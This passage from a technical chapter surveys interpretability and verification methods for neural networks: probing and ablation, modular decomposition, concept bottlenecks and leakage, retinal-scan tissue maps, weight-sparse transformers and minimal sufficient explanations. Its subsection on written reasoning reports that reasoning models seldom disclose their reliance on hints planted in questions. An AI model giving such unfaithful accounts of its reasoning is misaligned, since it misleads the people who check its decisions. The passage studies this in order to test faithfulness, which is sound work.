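To test whether the network uses a property, the engineer has to intervene. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a method that removes the property from the activations and measures how the network's behaviour changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists four checks for a complete test. The property must be present before the removal, and removing it must make the network perform worse. Removing the same amount of random information must do less damage, since almost any removal does some. Putting the property back should bring performance close to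 its original level.

An ablation that leaves the decision unchanged can also mislead. If a network held two copies of h1 and gave each an output weight of 0.5, ablating one copy at (0.9, 0.3, 0.4) would leave y at 0.3. The car would still brake, even though its decision depends entirely on the quantity h1 measures. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes the general point that ablating a single direction "is not a necessity test". Training a new probe after the ablation would reveal the remaining copy.

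Huang and Chang (2025) found in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* that the information that can be decoded from a network's activations can differ from the information the network uses. They trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid. This type of network cuts an image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch, and a summary token from which it produces its answer. They compared probes with activation patching, in which they copied a token from the network's run on one image into its run on another and recomputed the rest.

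In the final layers, probes read the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching these tokens did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, yet copying a shape's token from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The summary token contained the count by the middle layers but affected the answer only in the final layers. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, though only in one small network with artificial images.

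Patching alone isn't enough either. In images with four shapes, copying the middle-layer tokens moved the answer towards 4 but never all the way, so those tokens influenced the count without carrying it accurately. An intermediate result has to pass both kinds of test, because its definition requires both a correct meaning and an effect on the output.

### Looking for modules

A part can also be much larger than a neuron or a direction. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for modules, meaning sets of weights that perform a particular function. They froze a trained network's weights and trained a mask that keeps or deletes each one. The training rewarded good performance on one function and penalised every weight kept, so the remaining weights were roughly those the function needs.

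In a network that could either add or multiply two numbers, the two operations used partly separate weights, particularly in the hidden layers. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Another network, which had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, from separate inputs, learned addition separately for each sum instead of reusing the same weights. When the researchers deleted every weight that the first sum needed, accuracy on that sum fell to 20% while accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. The separation was even clearer in a recurrent network, which processes its input in steps, where accuracy was 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second.

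This is only partly encouraging for verification. Separate functions may have separate weights, but a proof that one part of a network adds correctly would not cover another part that also adds. The modules may also not match human categories. When Csordás and colleagues deleted the weights that an image classifier needed only for aeroplanes, it began to label aeroplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

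Later studies have not settled the matter. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) calls the evidence on modularity mixed. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) obtained task-specific modules, but by training with a penalty that favours few weights, which is not quite ordinary training.

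### Splitting a classifier without changing its decisions

Two classifiers can have the same test accuracy and still differ on borderline inputs. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) therefore judge a decomposition by what happens near the decision boundary, the set of inputs where an arbitrarily small change can switch the predicted class. In the braking network, the boundary is where y equals 0.1.

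The boundary neighbourhood N_τ contains every input within a distance τ of the boundary. Each component k uses a set S_k of the original network's units, and S is the set of all its units. The network counts as decomposable if its components satisfy three conditions:

```
Disagreement:  Pr[ split(x) ≠ original(x), given x in N_τ ] ≤ ε
Overlap:       |S_i ∩ S_j| / |S_i ∪ S_j| ≤ γ   for every pair i, j
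Size:          |S_k| / |S| ≤ 1 − η             for every k
```

Here split(x) is the class that the recombined components predict. If one component uses neurons 1 to 4 and another uses neurons 3 to 6, they share two neurons out of six, an overlap of 0.33. Without the overlap limit, a set of nearly identical components would pass.

To search for such a split, Lee and colleagues use a procedure called SAVED, which has four stages:

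1. Create one component for each class. It starts as the whole network and outputs the score for its own class and the highest score among the others.
2. Generate inputs near the boundary by altering an example until its predicted class changes, then repeatedly halving the gap between two versions with different classes.
3. Learn a mask for each component that deletes whole neurons or channels, with the weights frozen. The training rewards correct classification, including on the new inputs, and aims to delete half the units.
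4. Recombine the components by choosing the class whose component gives the highest score, and check the conditions.

Nobody can compute the true distance to the boundary for a large network. Lee and colleagues instead use the margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores, and measure disagreement on the 20% of samples with the smallest margins. They set ε to 0.1, γ to 0.5 and η to 0.3.

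They tested BERT-small, a language transformer, on sorting texts into 14 topics (DBPedia-14) and news into four (AG News). They also tested two image models on sorting pictures into the ten classes of CIFAR-10. These were ResNet-34, a convolutional network, which scans a picture with small filters, and DeiT-small, a vision transformer. For the image models, they report which conditions failed but not the figures.

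| Network and task | Disagreement | Largest overlap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, DBPedia-14 | 0.0521 | 0.3629 | Passes |
| BERT-small, AG News | 0.2125 | 0.3950 | Fails on disagreement |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | Above 0.1 | Within 0.5 | Fails on disagreement |
| DeiT-small, CIFAR-10 | Above 0.1 | Within 0.5 | Fails on disagreement |

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers "largely preserve semantic boundaries" and that vision networks often do not, because they share features between classes. The evidence for this is limited to one pass in two language tasks and results on a single image dataset. The outcome also depends on how the search starts. On DBPedia-14, the same procedure failed when the masks initially favoured neurons with large weights, with a disagreement of 0.1272 and an overlap of 0.9223. So where SAVED failed on images, it may have missed a valid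 split.

The successful case also has limits. Allowing for sampling error raises the disagreement from 0.0521 to 0.0636 at 95% confidence, still below 0.1. However, this correction doesn't cover the possibility that some inputs close to the boundary have large margins, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that their sample covers the whole neighbourhood. Some components are also much weaker than the combined figure suggests. The worst of the 14 disagreed with the original on 51% of close calls and the best on under 2%. Most of the errors disappeared only when the components were recombined, so an engineer verifying the components separately could not rely on the worst one.

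Their definition covers agreement in behaviour and a difference in the units that produce it, but not what those units mean. Every component does for one class what the whole network did for all of them, and none of the conditions concerns an intermediate value. A "brake" component could pass without anyone knowing that h1 measures surplus speed. It could also pass while relying on an irrelevant cue, as long as the original network relied on it too. Smaller components might still be easier to verify, but Lee and colleagues leave the connection to verification for future work.

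### Standard analyses of a known mechanism

These methods are all hard to judge on a trained network because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, chose a system whose mechanism engineers know completely. They applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles, as it started up three video games.

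Jonas and Kording simulated a MOS 6502 microprocessor running three video games and disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn, much as an engineer ablates neurons in a trained network. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Another 186 each stopped exactly one game, such as Donkey Kong, but those transistors implement simple functions, like adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game.

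Methods that only observe activity also gave misleading results. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. Another method used one region's past activity to predict another region's activity. It correctly found that the registers, which hold intermediate values, affect the accumulator, where results collect, but in one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Compressing the activity of all the transistors into six signals recovered the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing, which are real internal variables but explain little about how the chip computes.

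The processor has clearly separable parts, yet the standard methods failed to find most of them. A similar failure on a neural network is therefore weak evidence that the network has no parts. Likewise, if removing a neuron stops the car from braking, that does not show that the neuron represents braking. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they used the methods naively and that processors differ from brains. They also say it would have helped to run code that isolates a single operation, and to know that the chip contains adders so that they could search for one. Someone examining a neural network can apply both ideas by varying one feature at a time and stating which step they expect to find before looking for it.

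### Locating a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that the best place to repair a network is the part found responsible for the error. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could reproduce.

The researchers used causal tracing to locate a fact in the model. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. If most of it returns, those layers carry the fact. Separately, they used an editing method called ROME to change one layer's weights so that the model would give a false answer, and measured how much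 the probability of that answer rose.

Editing did not work better where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. ROME succeeded almost everywhere except in the last layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But across four editing methods and five versions of the editing problem, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

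Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where the model carries a fact rather than where best to edit it, and that an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Similarly, the braking network fails to brake at (0.5, 0.35, 1) because of the weight of −0.2 on h2, but doubling the weight on h1 also fixes the failure, since y becomes 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A successful repair therefore doesn't confirm where the fault was, and the obvious repair may not be the best one even when the diagnosis is correct. Hase and colleagues studied only short factual sentences in two language models, so their result may not apply to perception networks.

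### Parts at another level of description

A failure to find separable parts among neurons may only mean that neurons are the wrong units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue this in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, using recurrent networks trained on 11 simple tasks. One task is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. The researchers looked for a double dissociation, in which removing one part damages performance on only the first task and removing another damages performance on only the second.

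In networks with the smooth activation function tanh, removing groups of neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00, and searching for better groups raised it only to 0.08. The researchers then allowed a part to be a subspace, a set of directions that each combine many neurons. The score rose to 0.37 with directions at right angles to each other, and to 0.47 with more freely chosen directions. Networks with another activation function, softplus, scored 0.59 with whole neurons. The tanh networks therefore had separable parts that analysing single neurons could not reveal, although the separation was far from complete.

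Saha and colleagues report similar findings for vision and language models, but their evidence is weaker. They tested whether images with similar activations in one subspace shared content, and whether images with similar activations in another shared style. They did the same for meaning and grammar in sentences. Like a probe, this method shows what information a subspace contains, but not whether the model uses it.

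The argument applies to Lee and colleagues' image classifiers because SAVED can delete only whole neurons and channels. A valid split along other directions might exist, but superposition limits how clean it could be. In the three-object example, removing the pedestrian's direction means setting u to 0, and the estimate for a lone cyclist then falls from 1 to 0.75. Finding the directions also takes prior knowledge. Saha and colleagues had to choose two functions and train their method on examples of both. Until someone finds a part this way and tests it by intervention, an engineer has to treat that section of the computation as unexplained.

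## Training a network to give intermediate results

Engineers can choose meaningful intermediate values before training and build the network so that it has to compute its decision from them alone, rather than searching for such values in a finished network. They then know where each value is and what it is supposed to mean. They still have to check that it has that meaning after training and doesn't also carry other information.

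### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studied a design in which a network first predicts a set of human-chosen concepts and then uses only those predictions to reach its decision. One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts that radiologists use for the same purpose, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour.

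Write x for the input, c for the true concept values, which people supply as labels, and y for the correct decision. The two stages are then:

```
ĉ = g(x)    the first stage predicts the concepts
ŷ = f(ĉ)    the second stage turns them into a decision
```

For a car with a camera, g might turn an image into a closing speed and a distance. The second stage f might be the braking network without its brightness node, so the car brakes when ReLU(speed − distance) exceeds 0.1.

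Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as predictions move away from the correct values. Let L_C be the loss for the concepts and L_Y the loss for the decision, with Σ adding them up over the training examples. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages:

```
Independent:  choose g to minimise  Σ L_C(g(x), c)
              choose f to minimise  Σ L_Y(f(c), y)

Sequential:   choose g as above, then
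              choose f to minimise  Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

Joint:        choose f and g together to minimise
              Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c) ]
```

In independent training, f learns from the true concepts and receives g's errors only in use. In sequential training, f learns from the concepts g predicts, so it can adapt to those errors. In joint training, errors in the decision also change g, and λ sets the weight of concept accuracy relative to decision accuracy. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels lose their effect and the result is an ordinary network.

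Because the concepts are explicit, a person can correct one and recompute the decision. Suppose the camera network estimates a speed of 0.75 and a distance of 0.7. The difference is 0.05, and the car does not brake. If someone replaces the distance with the true value of 0.3, the difference becomes 0.45, and the car brakes.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the labels in their datasets, so their results don't account for mistakes by the person making the corrections. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. With all ten corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, although it had been slightly worse than the others before any correction. In a joint model with a λ of only 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error, so something other than the concepts must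 have been contributing to its accuracy.

### Leakage

A concept score leaks when it carries information about the decision that the concept itself does not contain. Suppose a braking network has a single concept, "obstacle near", but the car should brake only if the obstacle is near and the gap is closing. Joint training could produce these scores:

| Scene | Share of scenes | True concept | Concept score | Should the car brake? |
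|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, gap closing | 25% | 1 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Near, gap not closing | 25% | 1 | 0.65 | No |
| Not near | 50% | 0 | 0.05 | No |

If the second stage brakes when the score exceeds 0.8, every decision is right. The concept also looks perfect, since the score is above 0.5 exactly when an obstacle is near. But knowing only whether an obstacle is near is enough to get at most 75% of these decisions right. The difference between 0.95 and 0.65 also encodes whether the gap is closing. The concept loss penalises a score of 0.65 where the label is 1, but if λ is small, the better decisions outweigh the penalty.

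Leakage makes corrections unsafe. Suppose fog hides a near obstacle that is moving away, and the score is 0.05. An engineer who corrects the score to 1 is right about the obstacle, but the car now brakes unnecessarily. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsies. Its concepts describe only the tumour, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the score for tumour grade also encodes signs of spread, a doctor who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

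*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found leakage by training models with only one concept at a time. The joint models predicted the target better than is possible from the concept's true value alone. The independent and sequential models did about as well as predictions from the true value.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the correct decision, in bits, and the mutual information I(c, y) is the part of that uncertainty that knowing c removes. Their concepts-task leakage score for one concept is:

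```
CTL = max( 0,  I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y) )
```

In the example, the car should brake in a quarter of scenes, so H(y) is 0.811 bits. Knowing whether an obstacle is near removes 0.311 bits, or 38% of the uncertainty. Knowing the leaky score removes all the uncertainty, so CTL is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. A companion measure makes a similar comparison for pairs of concepts, since one concept's score can carry information about another.

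Leakage may not show up in accuracy figures at all. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, and both reached 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the task. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model did as well as a second stage trained on true concepts, and the other fell 67 percentage points short of that. In eight such comparisons across different datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

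A shortfall proves that a model leaks, but a model may also leak without one. For example, when the leaky braking network is given the true concept, it brakes for every near obstacle and gets 75% of decisions right. No second stage could do better with that concept, so the network has no shortfall, even though its CTL is 0.62.

The information scores also have weaknesses, because researchers have to estimate them from samples. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) proposed a related measure and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it. They tested it mainly on synthetic data.

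A model can also have a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts to make the decision. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. An engineer therefore has to confirm that a model predicts from its concepts before interpreting its leakage score.

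### Closing the leak

The simplest remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on. In the braking example, 0.95 and 0.65 both become 1, and accuracy drops from 100% to 75%. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also describes how rounding prevents leakage but lowers prediction performance. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) regards rounding as an ad hoc limit on the information a score can carry. Drawing on information theory, it distinguishes a sufficient representation, which keeps everything about a concept, from a minimal one, which keeps nothing else. Ordinary concept labels encourage a sufficient representation but do nothing to enforce a minimal one.

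For the braking network, a better remedy is to add the missing concept, "gap closing". With both concepts, a second stage can make every decision correctly from rounded values. Parisini and colleagues say the main causes of leakage include an incomplete set of concepts, too small a λ, and scores that can carry more information than the labels. They found that raising λ reduces leakage but never eliminates it, and that the model may learn the task poorly when λ is above about 10.

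*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a model of the dependencies between concepts and tests it for leakage in two ways. In the first test, the researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images so that they no longer match. A model that still predicts the target better than chance must be getting its information some other way. In the second, they compare the model's accuracy when it uses its own concepts with its accuracy when it uses the true ones. The new model showed no sign of leakage in either test. An earlier design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its second stage uses continuous scores.

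Some researchers consider leakage worth keeping. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) discusses models that compute f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is an unrestricted summary of the input that bypasses the concepts. Removing this bypass can substantially reduce accuracy when the concepts are incomplete, which is a good reason to keep it in a model that only has to be accurate. For verification, however, any information passed through ψ(x) is an unexplained part of the decision, and correcting a concept may not undo its influence.

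### Tissue maps for retinal scans

An intermediate result can be much more detailed than a list of concepts. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system, built for Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, that decides how urgently a patient needs to see a specialist. Its input is an optical coherence tomography scan, a three-dimensional image of the retina. A first network assigns each point in the scan to one of 15 classes, which include healthy tissues, signs of disease and image faults. A second network uses only this map to estimate the probabilities of ten diagnoses and recommend one of four referrals: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only.

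The two networks learned from different data. Clinicians labelled tissue by hand in 877 scans to train the first network, but only in about three of each scan's 128 slices. To train the second, the researchers ran the trained first network on 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients and paired the resulting maps with clinical labels. This is sequential training, as described above. The second network also receives a single class for each point instead of a continuous score, which prevents the kind of leakage in the braking example.

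The researchers tested the system on 997 other patients, taking the correct referral from each patient's later records. They trained five copies of each network and averaged the 25 predictions. The system's error rate was 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best of eight specialists who saw the same scans. The system was significantly more accurate than the other six. When the specialists could also see a photograph of the retina and the clinical notes, five of them performed nearly as well as the system. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

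The map was most useful when the system failed. On scans from another manufacturer's device, the error rate rose to 46.6%. The maps showed that this happened because the first network had labelled unfamiliar-looking structures as extra layers of the retina. The researchers added 152 hand-labelled scans from the new device and retrained only the first network, and the error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of 116 patients. If a single network had gone from scan to referral, nobody could have seen so directly which step had failed.

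A clinician can compare the map with the scan and check, for instance, whether a region labelled as fluid looks like fluid. She can reject a recommendation if a poor image has produced an absurd map. She can also compare the maps from the five copies of the first network, which tend to differ where the scan is ambiguous.

She cannot tell from the map how the second network reaches the referral, because that network is itself deep and its input has about 4.5 million labelled points. To find out whether a pocket of fluid affected the referral, she would have to remove it from the map and run the second network again. The map also omits whatever its 15 classes cannot express. De Fauw and colleagues note that it may not contain everything needed for other diagnoses, and suggest adding continuous features such as inflammation.

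Showing people the map does not necessarily help them either. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues, 2024), 30 optometrists each assessed 30 cases. They agreed with the reference diagnosis in 81% of cases without AI, 75% with the system's diagnosis, and 68% with its diagnosis and map, but they trusted the system more when they saw the map. The researchers deliberately chose many cases in which the system was wrong or uncertain, so these figures don't show the effects in ordinary practice. But the map also reduced agreement where the system's diagnosis was right, from 199 of 210 answers to 174.

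One possible reason is that some optometrists misunderstood what the map marked. In one healthy eye, it marked small areas of epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of tissue on the retina, and seven optometrists diagnosed it as a disease. The people who labelled the training maps had marked every trace of membrane, whereas clinicians diagnose it only when it matters to the patient, so the map was arguably correct by its own definition. The definition of an intermediate result therefore has to include its threshold, and the people who use the result have to know that threshold.

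Later evidence from community practices is less favourable than the original test. *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) found that the system could process images from only 204 of 396 participants. Among those, it recommended referral for 96% of the people who needed one but cleared only 20% of those who did not. The full report of the trial, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (2025), shows that the system did better when judged against its own preset referral rules than against the decisions of hospital experts. The rules therefore seem to cause some of the disagreement with the experts, and a clinician could not discover this by checking tissue maps.

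### Training with most weights at zero

Concept labels require someone to know the useful intermediate values in advance, which is rarely possible for a language model. Researchers can install hand-written symbolic programs in a transformer, or let training find the steps and only force them to be simple. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small language models for Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has few connections, so training is less likely to spread one feature over many neurons.

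To see whether this worked, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks with everything else in the network fixed at its average activation. A circuit is a subgraph of the network proposed as the mechanism for one behaviour. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

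One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in two steps:

1. An early layer computes two values at each position in the text. One is positive for any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, a later layer uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second value from there. Its sign determines which mark the model writes.

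Both values fit the definition of an intermediate result, at least on this task. Another circuit shows that such an account can help predict when a model will fail. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, then compares the average with a threshold. In simplified form, two opening brackets in 10 positions give 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05, less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives in 10. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

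These successes come from three circuits that the researchers chose for their apparent simplicity, spending about a day on each. In more complex tasks, features were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted one at a time, a far larger fraction than in dense models. A weight can still contribute differently to different circuits, so its meaning on one task may not hold on another.

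For the same capability, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Larger models improve this tradeoff between sparsity and capability, but Gao and colleagues could not keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reported the same limit on size.

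Gao and colleagues also tried to transfer the benefit to a dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with small translators between the two at each layer. Changing the quotation-mark value in the sparse model and translating the change made the dense model much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task, and they call these results preliminary.

### Written reasoning

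Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a reader can check each step. Nobody has to design these steps, but they count as intermediate results only if the model uses them to reach its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets four conditions for a faithful explanation. The steps must be causally relevant, the conclusion must depend on them, they must include every critical cause, and they must be sound.

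*FACT-E* (2026) models the process as Q → S → A, in which the question Q affects the answer A through the steps S. This is the structure of a concept bottleneck, but a language model does not enforce it. The model still has the question as input when it generates the answer, and this direct route from Q to A plays the same role as ψ(x) above.

A model's written steps can all be correct and still omit what decided its answer. To test for such omissions, researchers add a hint to the question and look at cases in which the hint changes the model's answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on the hint less than 20% of the time.

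Researchers can test whether the steps constrain the answer by inserting an error into one and letting the model continue. Suppose a model writes that a car approaching an obstacle 60 metres away at 20 metres per second will reach it in 3 seconds, which is under the limit of 4, so the car should brake. A researcher changes the 3 to a 6. If the model now concludes that the car need not brake, the step influenced the answer. If it still concludes that the car should brake, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the step or silently corrected the error.

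*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* ran tests of this kind and reports that the causal role of the written steps depends on how difficult the task is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work from 2025 that agrees with this, finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites a 2026 finding that models often keep writing steps long after they have settled on an answer. The review points out that most of these tests judge a whole response, which can hide large differences between steps, and it compares how important individual steps appear with how important they are.

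Written reasoning can therefore serve as an intermediate result on some tasks, but an engineer has to show by testing that it does so for her own model and declared domain. Without such tests, a readable chain of steps only gives her hypotheses about the decision, much like the input scores from integrated gradients.

### Choosing between built-in results and later analysis

People often object to interpretable designs because they expect them to be less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions at all, disputes that this is generally true. The comparisons by Koh and colleagues support neither side completely:

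| Task | Independent bottleneck | Joint bottleneck | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays, typical error in grade | 0.435 | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| Birds, wrong species | 24.0% | 19.9% | 17.5% |
| Birds on changed backgrounds, wrong species | 48.2% | 48.2% | 62.7% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck models performed as well as the standard network, and a sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match it. On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points in the joint model and 6.5 in the independent model. Joint training causes leakage, so the 6.5 points are a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost with a clean bottleneck. In the last comparison, each species appeared against one type of background in training and another in testing. The standard networks had relied more on the background, and the bottleneck models were clearly more accurate.

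De Fauw and colleagues made the same comparison for retinal scans. A network they trained to go directly from scan to referral also had an error rate of 5.5%. Together with the knee results, this shows that interpretable designs do not always reduce accuracy. Both tasks suit this approach, however, because doctors already knew which intermediate findings matter. Where nobody knows the right intermediate values, as with language models, the penalty for interpretability can be large, as weight-sparse training shows.

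Later analysis has a cost as well. Koh and colleagues trained linear probes to read the concepts from standard networks, and the probes were wrong about 9% of bird attributes, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. An engineer could choose between the two approaches as follows:

1. Find out whether retraining is possible. If a supplier delivers a fixed network, only later analysis remains.
2. List the intermediate values that an expert would use, and train a second stage on their true values alone. If its accuracy is too low for the intended use, the list is incomplete, and joint training will tend to fill the gap through leakage. Extend the list, or give up the bottleneck if nobody can say what is missing.
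3. Estimate the cost of the labels. De Fauw and colleagues kept it down by labelling a few slices per scan.
4. Train an independent model with rounded concepts and a standard network on the same data. Compare them on ordinary test data and under changed conditions, such as a new sensor. If the difference is acceptable, use the bottleneck.
5. If only continuous scores or joint training give enough accuracy, measure the leakage and replace the predicted concepts with true ones to see what happens. Treat any leaked information as unexplained.
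6. If the bottleneck fails these tests, keep the standard network and look for its intermediate results with probes and interventions, accepting that there may be few to find.

A built-in result also makes formal verification easier, because the second stage of a concept bottleneck can be small enough to verify exactly. For the camera network above, a verifier could prove that the car brakes whenever the estimated speed exceeds the estimated distance by more than 0.1. The accuracy of the first stage's estimates would still have to be tested statistically.

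## Proving which inputs were enough for a decision

An engineer who finds no meaningful values inside a finished network can still prove which inputs were enough for a decision. In the earlier example, she could check by hand that closing speed and distance were a sufficient explanation for braking at (0.9, 0.3, 0.4). For a camera image with hundreds of pixels, she needs a program to find a set of features and prove that it is sufficient.

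### The deletion algorithm

Let x be the input, S a set of its features, and ε the amount by which the other features may move. S is a sufficient explanation if the decision is the same for every input x' that meets these conditions:

```
x'_i = x_i            for every feature i in S
|x'_i − x_i| ≤ ε      for every other feature i
```

If the network outputs a number, such as a position in metres, the engineer also chooses a tolerance δ, and the output may change by at most δ. The complete input is always sufficient because nothing is left to vary, but it explains nothing. Researchers therefore look for a minimal explanation, which is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one feature is removed.

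The usual way to find one is a deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed and goes through them one at a time. At each step it frees one more feature and runs a verifier to determine whether the decision can now change. If the verifier proves that it cannot, the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes the feature again and adds it to the explanation. This is the run for the braking decision, with each free feature taking any value from 0 to 1:

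| Feature tried | Features free to vary | Lowest y | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Brightness | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | The car always brakes, so brightness stays free |
| Closing speed | Brightness, closing speed | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | The car may not brake, so speed is in the explanation |
| Distance | Brightness, distance | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | The car may not brake, so distance is in the explanation |

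The minimal explanation is closing speed and distance. One pass over the features is enough to find it, because a counterexample that exists when few features are free still exists when more are free. The counterexample for speed, which could be (0, 0.3, 0.4), also shows the engineer a change that would have prevented the braking.

If the verifier returns no answer, the algorithm has to keep the feature fixed. The explanation is still sufficient, but it may include unnecessary features.

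### Several explanations for one decision

At (0.9, 0.3, 0.4), every order of features leads to the same explanation, since a change in speed alone or distance alone can stop the braking. With narrower ranges, different orders can lead to different explanations. Suppose speed can change by up to 0.35 and distance by up to 0.45, while brightness can still take any value. The output y is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.1, so y can fall by almost 0.5 before the car stops braking. Speed can lower y by up to 0.35, distance by up to 0.45 and brightness by up to 0.1.

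If the algorithm frees speed first, it can free brightness too, because together they lower y by only 0.45. It then has to fix distance, so the explanation is distance alone. If it frees distance first, it can't free anything else, and the explanation is speed and brightness. Both explanations are minimal, but only the first is the smallest possible. A reader who saw only one of them might conclude that the inputs it leaves out played no part in the decision. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes more generally that one input can have several minimal explanations, each highlighting different aspects of it.

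The deletion algorithm needs one query per feature, or 784 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Each query is NP-complete for a ReLU network, so even this algorithm can be slow. Finding the smallest explanation is much harder, because the number of possible subsets doubles with every extra feature. Researchers usually settle for a minimal explanation and try to test the features in an order that makes it small.

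Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, measured how much the network's confidence changed when they set a pixel to zero or reversed its brightness, and freed the least sensitive pixels first. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the explanations averaged 181 pixels, compared with 294 when pixels were freed in random order. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, tried three orders on a different digit network. Their explanations had 153 pixels when they ordered pixels by sensitivity, 176 when they used Shapley values, a kind of input score, and 231 when they went through the image from start to finish. Input scores can therefore help to find an explanation, although the scores themselves are not proof.

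### VeriX and the taxiing aircraft

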